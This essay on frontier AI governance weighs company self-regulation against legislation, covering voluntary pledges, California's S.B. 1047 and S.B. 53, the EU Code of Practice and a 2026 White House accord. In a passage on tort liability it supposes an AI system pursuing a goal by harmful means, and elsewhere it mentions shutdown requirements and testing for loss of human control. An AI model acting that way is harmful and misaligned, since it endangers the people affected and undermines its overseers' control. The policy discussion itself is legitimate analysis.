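# Self-regulation or law for frontier AI, and whether developers should lead the policy debate

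## Two questions: who shapes the rules, and what legal form they take

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The term "developers" refers to these companies, not to the businesses that build on the models or the people the models affect. Since 2023, developers, governments and campaigners have argued over how to govern the technology. Their debate involves two questions. One is about process, or who leads the discussion of which dangers matter and what to do about them. The other is about the instrument, or the legal form of the result, which may be a promise or a law.

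Who shapes the rules is a separate question from what legal form they take, and much of the debate does not divide into companies and promises on one side and governments and laws on the other. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called on the heads of AI companies to regulate themselves, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," Johnson said in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). They disagreed about what legal form the rules should take. That same month the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, objected that a small number of private firms were in effect writing the rules of a new political order without input from citizens.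 A statute would not necessarily answer that objection, since Congress could pass one that the same firms had drafted.

Developers also don't always prefer voluntary promises to law. In 2023 OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models, which would require companies to get official permission before going ahead, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By mid-September 2026 the industry was warning urgently about its own technology while the president and Congress held back, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Two weeks later, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the two companies were also trying to shape the controls they were asking for, and that people had begun to wonder what they stood to gain. In early December Anthropic,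 OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Each combination of leader and legal form has at least one real case.

| | Voluntary scheme | Legislation, proposed or passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers lead** | A developer writes and publishes its own safety policy | Anthropic drafts transparency rules and recommends them to legislators |
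| **Public authorities lead** | A presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to models | A California state senator writes S.B. 1047, against strong industry opposition |

People tend to forget the top-right and bottom-left corners, where a developer proposes text for a law or the government writes voluntary rules. Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework while several American states were debating bills, and offered it as a text that legislators at any level could adopt. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring a government review of new models before release, but the order of June 2026 let each company decide whether to take part. Officials had chosen the order's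 subject and written its text.

No real case fits neatly into one category. S.B. 1047 would have placed duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, then introduced a much lighter bill, S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already do. This could mean that lawmakers sensibly wrote tested practice into law, or that companies set the limit on what a law may demand, so the passage of a statute doesn't settle who shaped the rules.

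### From promise to statute

Self-regulation covers the rules that companies write, interpret and enforce for themselves, alone or through an industry body. One such body is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023. An older example, from social media, is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board is legally independent but funded by Meta, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* points out. There is no agreement on whether it resembles a court, an administrative agency or a human rights tribunal, so there is no settled standard for judging its work. Critics of self-regulation suspect that companies use it to improve their image and escape sanctions without changing their practices.

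A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often negotiated with a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own. Ordinary law still applies whether or not a company has made such a promise. In the United States, a company that breaks its word to the public may be committing a deceptive practice, which falls under the Federal Trade Commission's authority. Other statutes apply to AI without mentioning it. Plaintiffs in a class action over a breach at the AI company Hugging Face allege that OpenAI violated a California computer-fraud law, and that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

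Soft law, the wider category, covers guidance, standards and pledges that influence conduct without being legally binding. It includes company promises and testing guidelines from government agencies. States also make soft law among themselves. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union made the very weak commitment to keep discussing how to deploy AI safely.

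Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body or a private auditor applies the rules, but a public authority approves them and can override the result. This power to override distinguishes it from plain self-regulation. The White House accord of September 2026, which six company leaders signed, provides for an external auditor but is still self-regulation. President Donald Trump described it by saying "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also talked of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. If that committee were a public body with power to approve or reject the rules, the accord would start to become supervised self-regulation.

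Statutory regulation, finally, consists of duties that a legislature sets and that public authorities or courts enforce.

### One duty in four legal forms

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of a European code of practice, a set of company pledges from a summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal. All nine texts include a duty to publish a safety framework. In this document, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. The duty is worded similarly in each text, so the main difference is who, if anyone, enforces it.

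| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | The developer's own staff | Whatever the company decides, plus bad publicity if word gets out | The developer, at any time |
| Pledge to a government | Developers and officials, by negotiation | Journalists and nonprofits, without formal powers | Embarrassment, and perhaps pressure for a law | The parties, by a new pledge; a company can also walk away |
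| Audited industry standard | An industry or expert body | An outside auditor | A failed audit and loss of good standing; a penalty only if a public authority supervises | The body that wrote it, with official approval if supervised |
| Statute | A legislature | A public authority | A fine | The legislature |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have policies of the first kind. A company policy is the easiest of the four to improve, because a team that discovers a new danger can rewrite it the same week, but it is just as easy to weaken.

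The policy became a pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in the form of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty companies have signed. CSIS thinks the companies probably negotiated the text over several rounds in the weeks before the summit. Together with Anthropic's proposal, the commitments are the lightest of the nine. CSIS interprets this as the companies wanting to make their own decisions, suited to their products and business models, rather than wanting to do as little as possible about safety. Outsiders can now hold a company that had only a private policy to the text it signed, and a public tracker grades the signatories on how well they have kept their commitments.

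The audited standard has no pure example yet, but the nearest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil these duties, so the Code supplies it for companies that choose to sign. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model closely resembles one already known to be safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry complained that even this went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS calls the arrangement coregulatory, which is accurate because a developer that refuses to sign the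 Code still owes the four duties in the Act. The American accord has no such statute behind it, and its external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, as Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

California's S.B. 53 puts the duty to publish a framework into statute. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the developer took in at least $500 million in the previous year. The table needs a qualification here, because the developer still writes the framework and may redact parts of it to protect commercial secrets. Legislators added a compulsory outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before passing it, so a developer need only disclose whether it used one. Illinois lawmakers kept the requirement in their own bill.

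Statutes also differ in how hard they are to change. An early version of S.B. 53 required the state's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but extending the law to them would have required new legislation. The final text omitted even the reporting requirement. Under the EU's Act, by contrast, the European AI Office can place a smaller model in the strictest category by its own decision.

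These forms can also follow one another. The signatories of the September 2026 accord acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their steps into law. A pledge may therefore be a trial run for a statute or a substitute for one, and observers cannot tell which when it is signed.

### Who takes part

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies people discuss before anyone drafts a rule. Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules, or their enforcement, to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Writers on AI often use the second term when their evidence concerns the first. For example, Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* discusses the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It notes that the official programme used the term "frontier AI", which echoes the name of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. It also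 reports that 11 of the organisations present published an open letter complaining that the summit dwelt on future dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination and lost jobs. The article describes this sort of company influence as regulatory capture. The episode suggests agenda-setting instead, because the summit made no rules and a shared phrase is weak evidence of control. Capture is harder to establish, because one would have to show that a rule was worse for the public than it would have been without the industry's influence.

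Agenda-setting can include choosing the concept a debate starts from. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had begun to distrust the approach of listing risks, partly because so many companies were happy to sign up to it. She would instead start from people's rights and ask how to protect them.

CSIS names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the firms advising regulators on nearly every text it studied. The government participants are the White House and Congress, the state legislatures and governors, and the institutions of the EU. The Trump administration wants preemption, a federal law that would override the states' AI laws. Academic experts work across jurisdictions. Bengio campaigned for S.B. 1047 before he worked on the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both that code and the report on frontier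 AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Civil society, including trade unions and rights and consumer organisations, takes part on both sides of the Atlantic, often through the same groups and in some cases with money from the same philanthropies. CSIS found voices from the Global South conspicuously absent. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the Bletchley summit, said that its main conversations left out the harm AI does to data labellers, the workers who prepare training data.

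### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House; four of them found the Frontier Model Forum.
- **November 2023:** 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- **May 2024:** Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **June 2024:** The EU enacts its AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's S.B. 1047.
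- **September 2025:** Newsom signs the lighter S.B. 53.
- **December 2025:** New York enacts its RAISE Act on frontier AI; Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** A presidential order sets up voluntary government access to models before release.
- **September 2026:** Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- **December 2026:** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for strict limits on the same day.

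## The case for letting developers regulate themselves

The arguments behind the White House accord of September 2026 predate frontier AI, and the people who make them don't all want the same thing. Some think company promises are enough, as long as courts and agencies keep enforcing the laws that apply to every business. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, attribute this view to libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who argues for "permissionless innovation". Within those laws, developers could build what they like without asking first, and the government would help the industry regulate itself.

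Others think promises are the best tool only for now, because nobody yet knows how to write a good statute. One of them is Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who called soft law a "second-best approach" in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019). He acknowledged that only well-meaning companies comply, that the wording is often too vague for anyone to check compliance, and that a code can make it look as if someone is dealing with a problem when nobody is.

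### Expertise and the pacing problem

A developer's engineers can test and take apart a model before anyone outside the company has used it, so they know more about it than any official does. An essay in City Journal accepts that AI needs regulation but argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate it, and that the companies causing the disruption will have to frame the rules. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, made a milder claim in September 2026, when he said his committee was looking for a way forward and "really can't do it without members of the industry", as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. In the press briefing after the accord, Trump said that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine.

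Even if Guthrie's claim is true, a committee could question developers closely and then write its own law. The City Journal essay would have the companies do the framing. The case for self-regulation depends on a stronger claim, that outsiders can't acquire the relevant knowledge in a usable form even with the developers' help.

The argument from speed is known as the pacing problem. Technology changes faster than traditional regulatory systems can follow, so a gap opens between what companies are doing and what the law covers. Marchant gives further reasons to expect a gap in the case of AI. The technology spans many industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies, and some of the worries about it, from unemployment to a future superintelligence, fall under no existing agency. Nobody can confidently predict how it will develop, and competing governments hesitate to restrict it. He concluded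 in 2019 that comprehensive regulation was some way off, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and ill-suited response. The European Union passed its AI Act five years later without such a disaster, though the United States still has no federal counterpart.

Soft law is supposed to fill the gap. A company or standards body can adopt a code quickly and revise it when it stops working, and several bodies can try different codes at once. A code can also apply across borders and cover matters outside any agency's statutory powers. Marchant's favourite example of relying on hard law instead is nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law would do. When he wrote, the United States still had no statute specific to the field.

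Besides the problem of speed, Thierer argues in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that regulation is close to permanent once it exists and that a fragmented society struggles to agree on any. He too calls soft law the second-best option. When the Biden administration announced pledges from AI companies in 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, welcomed them because officials and companies could write and refine them much faster than a law.

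The Trump administration reasoned similarly in its June 2026 order on early access to models. It asked developers to submit an unreleased model for assessment up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners, on the theory that a longer review might slow American innovation. The order also rules out compulsory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists calls the order a textbook example of soft law.

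That example also shows a limit of the pacing argument, because soft law includes codes that governments write. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from around the world, and governments had set up more of them than any other kind of body. Someone can accept Marchant's argument about speed and still want officials, rather than developers, to write the code.

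### Legislating too early

Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous are new, and researchers keep replacing them. A law that prescribed today's tests would oblige companies to keep running them after better ones became available. In 2018, witnesses warned Britain's House of Lords that a prescriptive law could be almost out of date by the time it passed, and the Lords decided that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer asks Congress for a pause on new rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in a Cato Institute commentary, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

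A rule can do more harm than the danger it addresses, and it is hard to tell in advance which rules will. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, points to the National Environmental Policy Act. Congress meant it to protect the environment, but full reviews under it sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean-energy projects. Driverless cars may be a similar case. Wildeford thinks they are probably already safer than human drivers, yet regulators hold them to standards that keep most of them off the road.

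Wildeford also raises the best objection to his own argument. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Societies have usually learned to regulate after failures like this one. But a bad enough AI failure might leave nobody to learn from it, so waiting for evidence before regulating means assuming that people would survive the failure that provides it.

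Critics can also say that a law need not fix any method in place. California's S.B. 53, for example, leaves the contents of a safety framework largely to the developer. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly reply that legislators were able to write such a flexible duty because several companies had already published frameworks, so everybody knew roughly what one looked like. Defenders have less to say about catastrophe. They can correctly point out that a bad rule may give people a false sense of safety, but that is a reason to draft carefully and doesn't show that waiting is safer.

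### Compliance costs

One argument for self-regulation is that strict rules protect the largest developers from competition, a result that people who distrust those developers would not want. Thierer quoted the line "Paperwork favors the powerful" to a House subcommittee in September 2025. Lawyers, audits and reports cost a small business almost as much as a large one. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay, while a start-up may have to choose between hiring a compliance officer and hiring another engineer.

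In the United States, the complaint is mostly about the number of rules, since each of the fifty states can pass its own. Marar (2026) argues in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* that the burdens accumulate until they hold back development and competition.

The new laws on frontier AI largely avoid this problem by setting thresholds. No small start-up comes near the revenue and computing thresholds in S.B. 53. Supporters of the cost argument can answer that thresholds can change, and that European officials can already make exceptions to theirs. Smaller businesses that build products on frontier models also face a different set of state laws. Duball notes that the states have concentrated on chatbots and on automated decisions, such as those about hiring or credit. The cost argument is stronger against those laws than against a statute that covers half a dozen very large companies.

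The writers who object to fifty sets of state rules want one federal law to replace them. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told the subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly on a national framework without European-style regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed a Senate proposal in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026). He wrote that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. This argument supports self-regulation only if the federal law requires very little of developers.

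### The race with China

Trump presents AI as a contest between the United States and China that only one of them can win. On the day of the accord he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The argument is that rules slow American developers and China won't impose similar ones on its own, so the United States loses ground and gets nothing in return. Guthrie called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to follow an American example out of altruism. Vice President JD Vance has also objected to a "one-world governance structure" for AI.

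Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, rejected the premise at the same September event as Guthrie. "This is not an arms race that you win," he said. "It's an arms race that we need to end." Casar wants to pause the most dangerous research, set up a federal agency and have the United States lead on diplomacy. Guthrie would answer that diplomacy needs a willing partner. China showed some sign of being one the week before the accord, when it agreed with the United States on a channel for handling incidents involving AI. Trump was lukewarm about going further. "Because we're leading," he said, according to Rugaber and colleagues. "Why would I want to do anything?"

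That remark is awkward for his own side. If the United States leads by a lot, as Trump also said that day, a few weeks of safety review would put its lead at less risk than if it were barely ahead. How much the race matters also depends on how long a rule delays developers. Publishing a safety framework takes little time, but government approval before release, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing as part of a bipartisan bill that September, could take much more. The China argument is a serious objection to long delays at the frontier, but it gives little reason to oppose requiring companies to tell the public what they test for.

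### Reputation, insurers and existing law

Defenders of self-regulation say that developers are already legally accountable. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that existing regulations hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws still lets states enforce their general laws. Wildeford cites the case of a political consultant who used AI to clone President Joe Biden's voice and discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Nobody had tested election law against such a use of AI, but a 1991 statute forbids automated calls with a recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million.

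Tort law, which lets people sue for harm that someone else has wrongly caused, goes further because it can hold the developer liable. Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who say a developer might have to pay if it carelessly develops a model that creates a spreading computer worm, if its system pursues a goal by harmful means, or if it leaves out reasonable safeguards against malicious users.

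Private parties can apply pressure too. Insurers can make proper risk management a condition of liability cover, as some did with nanotechnology. Business customers can insist on a certificate before they buy. Marchant's best example comes from stem cell research, where the top journals won't publish scientists who ignore the field's agreed standards, so scientists who want a career follow them even where the law doesn't require it.

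A company that depends on public trust also has a selfish reason to be careful. Once it has made a public promise, officials and journalists can hold it to its word. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to make safety claims with enough confidence "that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

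Developers also have a selfish reason to move fast. Wildeford describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by defecting although all would do better if none did. A developer that skips a safety step saves money and ships sooner, so its rivals feel they must skip it too. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition as one reason. Lawfare expects individual labs to keep making small cuts to safety until they can coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

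Customers don't solve this problem, because someone who buys a coding assistant can tell whether it writes good code but not whether the next version will help a stranger make a pathogen. The people who would suffer also aren't party to the sale. Nor does a company's promise automatically create private pressure to keep it. About two thirds of the 634 programmes in Marchant and Gutierrez's collection had no public mechanism to ensure they were carried out.

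The usual reply is that companies can escape the dilemma by acting together. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one". Coordination helps only if the group can detect cheating by a member and respond to it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing body, can't compel a developer to join, and Elon Musk's xAI stayed out.

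Liability has a different weakness, which is that nobody is sure how it applies to AI. In the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Some companies will respond to this uncertainty by taking extra care, while others will insure against it and carry on. Courts will resolve some of this uncertainty as they decide cases, including the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Even then, developers would pay damages only after the harm had occurred, and none could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

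### The stage argument

Most of what defenders say about pledges treats them as an alternative to law. Wildeford treats them as the early part of making one. He thinks industries typically acquire their safety rules in the following order:

1. A company writes a policy for itself, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework.
2. Governments gather these efforts into a shared pledge, with broad goals and no legal penalty, like the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024.
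3. Companies find out by trial how to meet the goals, and the methods that work spread until they are ordinary practice in the industry.
4. If too few companies follow the practice, or it proves inadequate, a legislature makes it compulsory and perhaps adds to it.

Courts can give a practice legal weight before any legislature does. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, but no statute defines reasonable care for a frontier model, so a judge or jury will often look at what similar companies do. According to Wildeford, a precaution starts to count when companies take it consistently in response to a recognised risk, experts generally agree that it is a good idea, and it is common, though not necessarily universal.

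A voluntary promise by some developers can raise the legal risk for a developer that refused to make one. Suppose most developers test their models for help with biological weapons before release, and one doesn't. If someone then uses its model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can ask why the company skipped a test that its competitors routinely run. Marchant makes the same point about courts, and adds that insurers can push companies in the same direction by refusing cover.

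Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and the federal regulator later based its rules on those practices. In 2018 the House of Lords similarly recommended a code of conduct for AI that could become the basis for a statute if one were needed.

At least one voluntary commitment by frontier AI developers has become law. Companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and sixteen months later California required it. A federal requirement may follow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a frontier developer proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states.

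Wildeford doubts that the sequence is quick enough for AI. Aviation had decades to go through it, whereas AI systems often take only two or three years to go from guessing at random on a task to outperforming people. He therefore thinks governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would, and accept that some of the rules will be poor.

A second difficulty is that companies have a motive to stop the process halfway. Marchant explains that guidelines for driverless cars have a chance of working because manufacturers want to prevent formal regulation, which would cost them more. A company with that motive will take its promise seriously only while it believes that a law might come. Yet Trump signed the September accord while still opposing the federal legislation that might follow it. His opposition weakens the pledge, whatever the merits of that legislation. The Atlantic Council's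 *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

The negligence route has a similar flaw. If courts base their standard on common practice, developers as a group benefit when common practice is undemanding, and a company that makes an ambitious promise helps set the standard that a future claimant will use against it. Wildeford's conditions reduce this problem, since expert opinion counts as well as custom, but they don't remove it. A precaution that hardly any developers take won't count as common practice, even if experts strongly favor it.

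### The accord and its defenders

Supporters of the White House accord gave different reasons for it. Trump seemed to think promises were enough. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who misused the models. Huang denied that safety and innovation conflict, since developers are building technology for both. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made the related point that companies need latitude to improve both the safety and the abilities of their models.

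Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the accord as provisional, telling reporters that "this is a start", and stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying that the technology had "very real risks", that the mechanism for dealing with them was still under discussion, and that everyone needed to work together to win the AI race safely.

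Cato defended the accord two weeks later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) credited it with charting a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI and called it "in many ways a positive step", but said it left other governance questions unanswered. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

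Cato's writers don't want to rely on pledges forever. In September, *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) allowed for new governance where markets clearly fail, or where uncertainty about the rules is holding back important development. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) saw an opening for light-touch legislation, arguing that a heavier bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, says it is good for businesses to know the rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law by August 2026.

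Part of the reason may be that, according to ARI, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. A developer in that position has no statute to obey, but it can't plan a release because it doesn't know what standard officials will apply.

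## The case that developers should not lead the policy conversation

The federal blueprints from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would turn some promises into law, but developers would still have chosen what the law covered. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that all three came out in June 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, the chief executives of the leading American companies published what amounted to a governance regime in instalments that summer, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

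Anyone may publish a proposal, though, and these had no legal force. Critics object to the influence that developers' proposals have over everybody else's. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rules for AI will decide which dangers developers must guard against, and who bears the cost of the rest.
2. Developers stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the rules are.
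3. Whoever leads the discussion influences which dangers and remedies legislators consider.
4. People with a large financial stake in a set of rules should not have that influence if others are able to lead and have a better claim to do so.
5. Legislators, independent researchers and the people AI affects are able to lead, and they have a better claim.
6. Therefore developers should not lead.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third is a claim about how politics works, which evidence on lobbying can support or undermine. Without its condition about other people, the fourth would bar doctors from ever leading a discussion of medical standards, because they earn their living from medicine. But that condition makes the argument depend on the fifth premise, which is the one opponents usually dispute. They say that outsiders don't know enough to lead, or that the groups offering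 to lead have no better claim than the companies.

### How much the critics want

The weakest version of the claim that developers should not lead is that legislators should also hear from other people. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, told Lawfare in 2026 that "we need more voices outside of the frontier labs and the governments". Few people seem to disagree, partly because a committee can meet this demand by inviting a few more witnesses.

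An open letter of October 2026, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, sets out the same position more fully. Its 84 signatories are academics, civil-society organisations and technical experts, mostly from the Global South. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) describes the letter as favouring assessments that use frameworks developed jointly by companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. Pielemeier runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the letter. The signatories want developers to take part in the policy conversation, along with many people who currently don't.

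Other critics say that developers may comment on the policy agenda but should not set it. The research institute Data & Society wrote in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) that nobody needed the industry to choose the values that would shape AI, and asked for government regulation based on people's rights. A coalition responded to a Senate plan for AI policy with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). The coalition argued that civil society wanted more than a place in the discussion and that the public interest should lead it.

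The most demanding version of this case would keep developers out of drafting altogether. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), comes closest to this position. The three groups expected that any regime that relies on voluntary compliance or "otherwise outsources key aspects of the process to industry" would fail. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and a coalition of more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan, whose mission statement says that lobbyists for the technology and oil industries must not "write the rules for AI".

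However, neither text says that legislators should refuse a company's comments on a draft. The 2023 framework's main example of such outsourcing is a regime that relies on audits, especially those done by companies themselves or their contractors. As for the coalition's statement, a lobbyist who writes a bill has far more power than an engineer who corrects a definition in it. Few if any of these groups openly support a complete ban on industry help with drafting. The position worth testing is the one most of them hold, that developers should not set the agenda.

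### Money and motive

Developers earn more under light rules, or under heavy rules that hurt their rivals more than them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed a body for AI modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In Fortune (2026), the technology analyst Carmi Levy called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap", and Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation would necessarily produce conflicts of interest.

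A conflict of interest can do damage even when nobody lies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers funding their own evaluators to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. An agency knew it could lose a disappointed customer to a competitor, so it had a reason to be generous in close cases.

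A developer's motive does not refute its argument. If Anthropic drafts a good transparency bill, the bill is good no matter who profits from it, and anyone can read the text and judge it. But much of what developers tell legislators is testimony. When a company reports that a safeguard would be impractical or that a test would take six months, outsiders often have to take its word for it, so its motive matters as a witness's would in court.

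A developer's motives matter even more for what it leaves out of a policy blueprint than for what it includes. The blueprint could contain only sound proposals and still omit the rules that would burden the developer most. A legislator who checked each proposal on its merits would not notice the omission. This is the best reason to distinguish between letting developers contribute and letting them set the agenda, because other people can correct a flawed proposal more easily than they can notice a missing one.

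The same reasoning makes developers more believable when they say things that could hurt them. In the digital-rights group Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer doubts that the public can trust anything the companies' leaders say, yet wants it to believe them about the danger. These positions are compatible because a company that calls its own product dangerous invites lawsuits and regulation, which gives it some reason to keep quiet. More than 60 organisations and experts reasoned similarly when they called for a global moratorium on frontier AI that September. Their statement, reproduced in full in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), treats the developers' new willingness to slow down as "a significant admission".

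Developers can also profit from their warnings, though. The warnings show investors how powerful a model is, and they may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Greer asks for laws that neither entrench the largest companies nor undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A developer's warning is therefore better evidence that a danger exists than that the developer's preferred remedy is right.

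Developers' employees don't always share their employer's interests either. Pielemeier notes that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". A rule that excluded everyone on a developer's payroll would exclude these employees.

### Who defines the problem

Most public argument about AI policy concerns particular proposals, such as whether to pause development or create an international agency. The political scientists Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that this focus reduces governance to carrying out an existing agenda and overlooks who influenced it.

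In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring outside testing of every model above a certain size for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. That rule is demanding by the standards of current American law. But a model could pass those tests and still help a landlord's software reject tenants unfairly or an employer's software cut someone's pay, because the tests don't cover those harms. Tenants, workers, defendants and consumers would be protected only if another law covered them.

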